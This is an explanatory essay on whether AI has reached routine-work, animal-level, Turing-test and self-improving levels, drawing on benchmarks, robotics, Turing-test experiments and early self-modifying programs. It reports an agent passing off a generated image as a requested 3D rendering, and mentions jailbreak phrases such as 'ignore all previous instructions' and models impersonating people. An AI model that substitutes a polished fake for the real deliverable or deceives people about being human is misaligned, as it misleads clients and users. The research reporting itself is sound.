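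The objection works against the general rule that whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec's 1988 claim, which was specifically about perception and movement. We can check whether robots are clumsier than one-year-olds without sampling every possible task. Jang (2020) argues that robots' clumsiness is no paradox, because the physical world is enormously complex and robots must respond to it constantly. On that view, robotics would be hard regardless of what evolution had done.

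Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate, easy skill that machines can learn without other skills. He points out that programs have reasoned well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and badly in open ones, such as law, where nobody can check millions of practice arguments quickly. The recent mathematical proofs fit this explanation, since a computer can check them.

His most useful warning is that robotics could improve as suddenly as computer vision did. Researchers used to cite vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement already existed when Moravec wrote his book, but computers weren't fast enough to use them. The paradox is therefore no substitute for looking at what machines can do now.

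### What counts as a routine task

Labour economists' standard definition of a routine task comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer has written. Their examples included record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly. They counted medical diagnosis, legal writing, truck driving and cleaning as non-routine because nobody could state the rules for doing them.

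If the ladder uses this definition, machines pass almost automatically, because a task counts as routine only if a machine can do it. Payroll programs passed decades before language models existed. The definition also predates systems that learn from examples, which can do a task without anyone writing down the rules. Forecasters who ask about routine work today usually use the term more loosely, to mean ordinary jobs that recur often but vary enough to require some judgement.

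### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures whether AI agents can finish paid freelance projects. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and included architecture, video, audio, data analysis and 3D design. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and input files, and produces whatever the client ordered.

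Three trained evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Another competent freelancer would probably not match the original work on every project, so a machine could equal a person without reaching 100 per cent.

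The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index began in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

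That is about four doublings in a little over a year, or one every three months. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. At this pace the score would pass 100 per cent in about four months, so growth has to slow down. Some of the rise up to July came from better ways of running the models. The evaluators first let agents spend up to $30 on each project, then raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision.

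Failures were often obvious in the early results. Evaluators judged 45.6 per cent of failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7 per cent to be incomplete, and some were both. Later failures could be harder to spot. For one bathroom design, the client wanted a rendering of a 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering. An automated judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the flaw. When the Center for AI Safety tried such a judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent.

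The index includes tasks that are too skilled to be a good test of routine work, such as redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone. It is also too easy in some ways, because it leaves out projects that need conversations with the client or months of follow-up, and it doesn't test whether an agent can do the same job a thousand times. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

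### OSWorld 2.0

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) are closer to everyday office work. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 108 of them, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and filling in the form on an old-fashioned website. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

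Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. Only the final state is scored, so an agent can take any route to them. A task counts as complete only if the agent gets full credit. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for the checkpoints it reached, was 54.8 per cent. The completion rate would matter more to an accountant, because a claim with the wrong amount is useless even if the other fields are correct.

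The agents rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or writing code, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on an older version of the test, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers now report scores above the human level on that version. An agent that can do each two-minute step may still be unable to finish an afternoon's work. On the longest workflows in OSWorld 2.0, the rate of full completion fell almost to zero.

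In the Remote Labor Index, however, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. This is probably because the tasks in the two benchmarks take long for different reasons. A freelance illustrator may spend ten hours drawing something that an AI model generates in minutes, whereas the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have many steps that depend on each other, so one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

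Models have improved since June, but it is unclear by how much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 89.3 per cent for the new model on OSWorld 2.1. This is a partial score on a later version of the test, and it covers only the tasks that run offline. The offline set had 82 of the 108 tasks in the August release of OSWorld 2.0, which *RSIAgent* (2026) used. An agent could get a partial score of 89.3 per cent by completing almost nine tasks in ten and making no progress on the rest, or by missing about three checkpoints on every task and completing none.

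*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more recent test. Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch's research is far from routine, though, so a model could fail these tasks and still be good at routine work such as expense claims.

### Animal minds in a simulated arena

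The Animal-AI Testbed is the best-known attempt to test machines the way psychologists test animals. A simulated creature searches an arena for food, and has to get round barriers, judge distances or remember where something went. The testbed has 300 tasks, each in three variants, grouped into ten levels. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that children aged six to ten did significantly better than the best AI systems entered in a competition based on the tasks. Three levels were hard for the children too, including the one on object permanence, the knowledge that something still exists when you can't see it.

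Those systems had learned by trial and error. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) describes later tests in which three language models controlled the creature: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models made three attempts at each of 40 tasks that 59 children had also done. In one experiment they received only an explanation of the arena and the possible actions, and in another they also saw an example of how to complete an easy level. The children outperformed the models.

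These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar game-like environments, went from nearly impossible for language models to manageable within six months. The comparison was also with children rather than living animals, and a machine that loses to a nine-year-old could still outperform a rat. The creature in the arena has no hands and can't fall over, so even a machine with a perfect score would not have been tested on much of what makes animals hard to copy.

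### Robots in real homes

Since the early 2000s, robot vacuum cleaners have been able to get around unfamiliar homes by bumping into chair legs, turning round and carrying on. That is roughly the competence of a simple insect, and picking things up is much harder for a robot.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of ordinary chores, such as using a key, scrubbing the grease off a pan and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, attempted them with its π0.6 model. The company didn't choose the tasks, which makes this a fairer test than most demonstrations. But it gave the model further training for them, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence that the robot could handle a new chore or kitchen.

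In April 2025, Physical Intelligence had tested an earlier model, π0.5, by having a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data came partly from about a hundred other homes. The robot could put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, though the company said it didn't always succeed. These trials tested something much closer to animal competence than a rehearsed demonstration does, but they lasted minutes rather than days.

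General-purpose models have since begun to control robots. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's claim that the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic also showed the model controlling physical robots as they solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and said the model had improved even at tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

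If independent researchers confirm this, it will be strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn to act in the physical world. But Anthropic ran the RoboDojo test itself, and a video of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Brooks argued in 2025 that robots trained mainly on video won't become dexterous, because video doesn't record touch. Unscrewing a cap is some evidence against his claim, but handling a greasy plate would be a better test.

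### Driverless cars

Driving is the strongest evidence that machines can handle part of the physical world. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane used it as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over, because nobody could write rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Alphabet's Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers.

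In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The company collected the mileage data itself. It also chose where its cars would operate, so the result doesn't extend to conditions such as snowy country roads. Although serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error, the difference is large.

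Unlike an animal, the cars also use detailed maps and can get advice from remote staff. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up. The cars were safe drivers, but they still needed supervision when many of them met the same unusual problem at once.

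### Clearing a table

Clearing a table after a meal shows how far apart the two readings are. In a canteen, a robot would handle the same trays and crockery every day, and engineers could arrange everything around it. In a stranger's home, it might find a half-eaten pie, a stack of greasy plates, a wine glass and an unopened letter. No single experiment covers every step, so the entries in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

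| Step | In the canteen | In a stranger's home | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the objects | Solved | Mostly solved | A clear glass stays on the table |
| Decide where each belongs | Solved, because engineers decide in advance | Unreliable | The letter goes in the bin |
| Pick up and carry | Solved for standard crockery | Unreliable with stacked, greasy or full dishes | A plate breaks or the sauce spills |
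| Check and put mistakes right | Partly solved, with sensors and a person on call | The weakest step | The robot stops with half the table still full |

On the routine-task reading, reliability matters most. A robot that handles each of twelve objects correctly 98 per cent of the time clears the whole table only 78 per cent of the time (0.98¹²), so somebody has to step in after about one meal in five. If the robot notices every failed grip and gets one more try, the figure rises above 99 per cent. A second try can't fix a broken glass, but most failures can be corrected. This is why it matters so much that the agents in OSWorld 2.0 neglect their own mistakes.

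On the competence reading, some of these failures don't count. A rat would find every crumb on the table and escape when someone came in, but it doesn't know that letters are not rubbish. No animal does, so a robot could throw the letter away and still be at the animal level. Dropping the plates, getting stuck behind a chair and failing to recover from a slip do put it below an animal.

### A verdict on each reading

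Machines passed the animal level long ago for jobs whose rules can be written down. They haven't passed it for varied office work without supervision, although they are improving quickly and can already do a good deal of it. That verdict would change if agents fully completed the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, rather than just earning partial credit, as often as skilled people do, over many repetitions of each task and without human intervention.

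AI still has not reached animal-level competence, at least if the animal is a mammal. Driverless cars come closest, but only at driving. A robot rat would change this if researchers could release it in an unfamiliar building, without a map or a remote operator, and it found its way around, got past obstacles and recovered from falls as well as living rats do. A household robot that cleared tables for weeks in homes it had never seen would be almost as convincing.

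## Has AI passed the Turing-test level?

This level has more direct evidence than the other two because people have been running versions of the Turing test for decades. In typed conversations of five and fifteen minutes, judges can no longer pick out the human when the machine is a language model with suitable instructions. In spoken conversations, judges could still recognise the AI systems of 2025, and few tests have used expert judges. Whether these results count as a pass depends on the rule for passing, and people have used several.

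### Contests before language models

The Loebner Prize, which the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded, ran from 1991 to 2019. Judges exchanged typed messages with programs and hidden people, and each year the program they found most human won a bronze medal. No program won the silver medal, for passing as human in text, or the gold, for passing a test that also included sound and pictures. Until 1995 each contestant discussed a single topic, so the early contests didn't test open conversation. The first winner did well partly because it imitated human typing errors.

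Some programs did better by playing a character from whom judges expected little. Kenneth Colby's PARRY (1972) imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling transcripts of its conversations from those of real patients, because a strange answer could be a symptom.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began in 2001, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, which excused its ignorance and bad grammar. In June 2014, at an event in London organised by the University of Reading, it convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test, because 33 per cent is more than the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. It would have fallen short if two of those ten judges had decided otherwise.

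### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, released the first results of a much better test in March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

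Each judge knew they were chatting with one person and one machine, in two windows side by side. The judge could ask about anything for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the human. A short delay before the machine's messages kept its speed from giving it away. A typical conversation had eight messages.

This test is harder for a machine than a two-party test, in which the judge talks to one contestant and says whether it is human. A judge who calls every contestant human would pass every machine in a two-party test, but here a judge who picks the machine has to reject a real person.

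| Machine | Games | Judges picked it as the human | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 123 | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 141 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without | 125 | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If every judge had guessed at random, GPT-4.5 with a persona would have won about 127 of its 254 games. It won 185, or 73 per cent. The standard deviation for guessing is √(254 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8 games, so the result is more than seven standard deviations above chance, a gap that luck would almost never produce. The sampling error on that 73 per cent is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a few gullible people can't account for the score.

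The test included ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, to check that judges weren't choosing at random. If they had been, they would have picked ELIZA as the human in half its games too.

The persona was a set of instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, and gave it recent news and some facts that the human players would know. Adding the persona therefore raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, but they tested it on new judges, so the selection didn't inflate the score.

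They argue that the prompt doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. That is reasonable if you only want to know whether a machine can pass, but the human players managed without a character sketch. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's view that the models could appear humanlike but were not as good at working out how to do so.

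### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other player's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried a joke. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's own example questions included chess and arithmetic.

The few judges who typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other player to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. It isn't clear whether these tricks work or whether the people who think of them are just better at the game. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful. Models train on text full of descriptions of love, which they can imitate.

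Judges most often explained their choices by citing the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. To pass, a machine therefore has to hide most of its knowledge, much as the machine Turing imagined had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each to test whether five minutes was too short. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5, which won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent). Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

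The drop from 73 to 59 per cent may reflect the different models rather than the extra time judges had. Llama 3.1 offers a better comparison. Against online workers, it won 65 per cent of five-minute games and 56 per cent of fifteen-minute ones. More time may have helped the judges, but with about 140 games in one group and 150 in the other, a nine-point difference could easily be chance.

In May 2026, two Finnish researchers tried to find a setting in which a model would fail (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*). They expected Finnish judges to spot ChatGPT 5.2, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in the country had trouble passing as majority Finns.

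The researchers gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. So at least one newer model could write effective instructions for seeming human, an ability Bergen had found lacking.

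But 36 games is a small sample. Among the 33 judges who decided, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one third to two thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, so the games did not really test long conversation.

Finnish judges went wrong mainly by trusting slang and sloppy grammar, and those who relied on these clues were wrong more often than right. Judges who looked for memories, tastes and feelings did slightly better than chance, which doesn't fit well with the American finding that questions about human experiences were of little use. An earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, came closest to a trial with experts. The model got the slang and facts of climbing right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

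Machines did much worse when people could hear them. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems from 2025, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people listened to recordings, most of them under a minute long, and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human. They judged each system to be human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

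What the systems said made sense, but listeners could recognize them by their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "ums" and audible breaths. The researchers also helped the systems a little by discarding recordings in which a system said it was a machine and by evening out the pauses. But the listeners could not ask their own questions, and speech systems have had a year to improve since then.

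In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. In Jones and Bergen's typed games, knowing about language models made no consistent difference. Experience with AI may help people notice a mechanical voice without helping them much with text. We can't tell from either result how well a professional who has spent months probing these models would do.

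### Where to set the pass mark

One rule, taken from Turing's forecast, is that judges must mistake the machine for the person at least 30 per cent of the time. A stricter rule requires at least 50 per cent, the rate expected if judges were guessing. The table applies both rules to the scores above. Because the tests differed in length and format, the table shows only how much the choice of rule matters.

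| Machine | Judged human | Turing's 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, 5 minutes | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 with a persona, 15 minutes | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| Eugene Goostman (2014) | 33% | Yes | No |
| Best speech system (2025) | 31% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |

Fooling judges 30 per cent of the time is not enough for this level of the ladder, which requires that judges do no better than guessing. By that standard, Goostman failed and GPT-4.5 with its persona passed.

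Researchers often use a slightly different rule, under which a machine passes if judges don't do significantly better than chance. This rule makes small tests easier to pass, because small samples rarely produce significant results. For example, GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 42 per cent of its 76 games against online workers, but that isn't significantly below half. ChatGPT 5.2 passed the Finnish test under a rule like this, so its pass is much weaker evidence than the pass in the American test.

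A score far above half is also odd. If judges pick the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time, reversing their choices would give the right answer 73 per cent of the time. Strictly, then, judges can tell GPT-4.5 from a person but mistake which is which. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and that one of two humans might well seem more human than the other. They suspect that the human players might have matched the model's score if they had also pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old.

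The most demanding rule in common discussion comes from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser pays for a $20,000 donation to the winner's chosen charity. Kurzweil based his prediction on the rapid growth of computing power and of knowledge about the brain. Kapor thought a machine without a body or human experiences would not pass as human.

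Under their terms, three judges each hold a two-hour typed interview with each of four contestants, a computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, or teach the other player something and check later whether they remember it. With only three judges, though, the result depends a good deal on luck. If each judge independently had a 30 per cent chance of being fooled, the machine would convince at least two of them about 22 per cent of the time. If the chance were 73 per cent, it would still fail about 18 per cent of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but one such contest would be a weaker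 measure of a model's average performance than several hundred short games.

### Whether people are too easy to fool

Sceptics often say that the Turing test measures human gullibility. People readily see minds in simple things, and 23 per cent of judges picked a program from 1966 as the human over a real person.

Some of those judges, however, chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. They were comparing it with their idea of a chatbot in 2025, which is polite and helpful. So the mistake came partly from wrong beliefs about machines and not just from carelessness.

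Gullibility also can't easily explain GPT-4.5's score, because a judge inclined to take anyone for human will take the real person for human too. Judges may instead have had the wrong idea of how people type. They had no training or feedback, and Jones and Bergen suggest that practice or a reward for accuracy might improve their performance. The passes so far show that a model can fool untrained people.

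### Block's table and Searle's room

Some philosophers would deny that a machine was intelligent even if no judge could ever tell it from a human. Tim Maudlin's look-up table resembles a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which could pass any typed test of fixed length. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into the time. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. All the intelligence in its answers comes from the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.

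Nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. If a judge types four ten-word messages and has 100 plausible choices for each word, there are 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible inputs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Llama 3.1 consists of 405 billion numbers and fits on an ordinary hard disk. It can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must have a more compact way to work out a reply.

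Block's table is therefore no reason to doubt that a particular existing machine is intelligent. This doesn't refute Block, who needed only a conceivable machine to show that passing the test is different from being intelligent.

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is a thought experiment about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers that look like a native speaker's. He understands neither the questions nor his answers, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

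One popular reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics think that this only hides the system inside the man. Segersven and Henttonen argue instead that dismissing the conversation as surface mimicry means underestimating how much competence fluent conversation requires. Searle could agree, since he never denied that the room would be competent, and the ladder requires only that competence.

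### Harnad's pen pal

Stevan Harnad distinguishes several levels of the Turing test. T2 requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in words alone. T3, his Total Turing Test, adds a robot body and requires the machine to be indistinguishable in everything a person can do, including recognising and handling the things it talks about.

Harnad compared a machine that has only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more words that need defining. To get out of this circle, the learner has to connect some words to things by seeing and touching them. Harnad therefore suspected that only a machine able to pass T3 could really pass T2.

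Harnad's T2 machine would be something like a pen pal that could write to you for a lifetime without giving itself away. Language models have passed typed tests without handling anything, but a five-minute chat is too short to make them a counterexample to his argument. The climbers' questions about fear suggest how the lack of a body might eventually show, while Jones and Bergen's results suggest that a model can get a long way on what people have written about their bodies. Short games won't settle whether the lack would show over a lifetime. A T3 robot, which could pass for a person, is a long way off, since no robot yet has the all-round competence of a rat.

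### Rapaport on credulous and incredulous judges

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that asking whether AI has passed "the" Turing test makes no sense, because there are only various Turing-like tests. He would rather know whether a system has passed many of them with many judges.

Rapaport separates Turing test judges into two kinds. A credulous judge has a friendly chat with the machine and treats it as a person because nothing seems wrong. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human. He thinks language models have passed with the credulous public and failed with the incredulous experts.

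The participants in Jones and Bergen's games don't fit either description well. They weren't experts, but they knew one player was a machine and were trying to identify it. An ideally intelligent human is also a strange standard for testing whether a machine can pass for a person, because plenty of people would fall short of it.

Rapaport lists 18 things that intelligence requires, including asking questions, remembering what one was told, planning, acting without being prompted and caring about truth. He says that models already have some of these and may have acquired others by the time anyone reads the list. In January 2026, for example, he saw no evidence that models could make plans of their own to carry out, but AI agents now complete large, multi-step software jobs. Other items concern how a system works inside, such as having a separate reasoning module. These are in tension with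 his claim that a judge should respond only to output, although he allows that how a system works matters when its output falls short.

According to Rapaport, passing the Turing test shows how people respond to a machine. He considers whether the machine is really intelligent a separate and less important question. He worries that people who find a chatbot fluent will also believe what it says. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged him with a professor of technology policy of the same name. The sentence was fluent, so a reader couldn't have detected the mistake from the writing alone.

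### Whether sceptics moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics change the rules whenever a machine succeeds. For decades the Turing test was the most famous goal in AI, but once models passed it, many people decided it had never measured anything important.

The complaint is unfair to the best-known critics. Searle and Block published their objections more than forty years before Jones and Bergen's games, and Kapor agreed to the two-hour interviews in 2002. None of them changed position because a machine had passed. Enthusiasts have changed the standard too, making it easier by treating Turing's 30 per cent forecast as a pass mark when Goostman reached it.

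The complaint is fairer when somebody accepted the test in advance and dropped it afterwards without giving a reason. Bergen did explain his change of mind, telling UC San Diego that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Too much knowledge can now reveal a machine, whereas when Turing wrote, the obvious sign would have been a lack of intelligence.

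Rapaport tries to guard against the charge by describing his list as research goals that machines could reach. Judges could try to guard against it by publishing their rule before the test, as Jones and Bergen did.

### What a pass has predicted

AI researchers used to expect that a machine would need language, knowledge, reasoning and the ability to learn before it could pass the Turing test. Language models have the first two. Their reasoning has improved greatly, reaching gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but learning has lagged behind. GPT-5 passed the fifteen-minute test, yet it scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-part scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. That weakness can go unnoticed in a fifteen-minute conversation, though a friend would notice it within a week.

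So the expected abilities arrived at different times, and some developed independently of the test. For example, the Olympiad results came from training systems for mathematical reasoning, without any need for them to pose as humans.

A model's score in the game is also a poor guide to what else it can do. GPT-4o without a persona scored about the same as ELIZA, which could only rearrange sentences, even though GPT-4o could write working programs and explain tax law. Adding a persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points without making it more capable. In another format, people compared real online discussions with simulated ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that they found it harder to spot discussions written by Llama 3 70B than by GPT-4o, which was the stronger model on most standard tests.

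Forecasters should not treat passing the Turing test as a sign that self-improving AI is close. Passing for human and writing better AI software rely on some of the same training, but developers can improve either ability without improving the other.

Turing's other prediction, that educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has only half come true. Rapaport finds that the public already talks this way, but educated opinion is divided.

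Reaching this level is a sign that a model could be used to impersonate people. Jones and Bergen point out that a model that can replace a stranger in a short chat can also be used to deceive people, or to take over jobs that consist of brief conversations. Bergen mentions bots that talk people into giving away their social security numbers. In the typed games, using chatbots often or knowing how they work did not reliably protect people from being fooled. Trying jailbreaks or typing nonsense did seem to help, and researchers could test whether teaching people these tricks makes them harder to fool. But developers could also train models to resist the tricks, so the lessons might not work for long.

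## What a program needs in order to improve itself in any domain

A chatbot can pass for a person without being able to change its own program. Since the 1970s, researchers have been building programs that can change themselves, and some of these improved for a while. The reasons they stopped improving help show what the self-improving level requires.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least four things. The most familiar is learning within a fixed design, as AlphaZero did with chess.

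A system can also rewrite the software around a fixed model. In an AI agent, this software is often called a scaffold or harness. It gives the language model instructions and tools, and controls how the model's answers are used. An agent that can write code can edit its own scaffold.

Training a successor model is a much bigger change. The system would have to write the training program, prepare the data, run the training and check the result. The new model would then take over the system's work.

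Finally, a system can choose which problems to work on. It might notice that it forgets what users told it last week, decide that this matters more than its weakness at chess, and find a way to check whether it has fixed the problem.

The self-improving level requires a system to choose its own problems and change its own program, but the definition doesn't specify how deep the changes must go. A system that could edit only its scaffold would qualify if the edits made it better at everything from medicine to diplomacy. Scaffold edits alone are unlikely to achieve this, because most of the system's reasoning happens in the model. A system built on a language model would probably have to train its own successors as well.

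### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat completed AM, short for Automated Mathematician, at Stanford in 1976. AM started with some basic concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. It stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, including ones for its definition, examples and generalisations. AM used some heuristics to propose concepts to explore and others to rate how interesting the results were, without being given a theorem to prove.

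One heuristic was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. When AM looked for pairs of equal sets, it found very few, so it loosened the definition of equality. One looser definition treated two sets as equal if they had the same number of elements, which led AM to the idea of number. It later found prime numbers and rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

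AM then stopped finding interesting things. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed this to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its existing heuristics suited sets, but number theory needed different ones. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another subject.

Lenat's Eurisko, the successor to AM, stored its heuristics in the same kind of record as its concepts, so one heuristic could work on another. Suppose a heuristic occasionally led to something good but usually wasted time. A second heuristic could detect this from the first one's results and propose a narrower version, perhaps by changing the slot that specified when to use it. Eurisko would then try the new heuristic and rate its worth. The second heuristic was also a record, so others could change it in turn. Toivanen, Järvisalo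 and colleagues call AM and Eurisko transformational because both programs could alter the space they were searching.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes trying the program of that name on eight subjects, including discovering heuristics for discovering heuristics. Its best-known success was in the war game Traveller, where Lenat used fleets it designed to win a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. But he guided the search, and claimed about 60 per cent of the credit.

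Learning new heuristics turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected, but trying to do it helped him and Brown understand why AM had worked. AM's concepts were short functions in Lisp, a programming language whose structure is close to that of mathematics, so small edits to them often produced meaningful mathematics. For example, the definition of equality for two lists checks that their first elements are equal and that the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the check on the first elements leaves a definition of two lists having the same length.

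A heuristic took much more code to write in Lisp, and a small edit to it usually produced nonsense. Lenat had some success after he broke heuristics into many small slots, so that changing one slot could again produce something meaningful. But a person then had to find a good way to represent each new kind of knowledge before the program could improve it.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, drew the same lesson from Eurisko, that small changes in what a program stores must correspond to meaningful changes in what it represents. He added a requirement he called closure, meaning that the program must be able to build new concepts from those it has already formed. Haase also noted that Lenat was unusual in going back to explain what had gone wrong. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called AM a methodological failure for AI, despite its interesting behaviour, because researchers hadn't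 followed it up to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Sceptics who dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy" cited AM and Eurisko more often than any other programs. Hall found this ironic because the two had come closest to the kind of learning everybody wanted. He accepted that many programs had stopped improving, but asked whether every possible program must do so.

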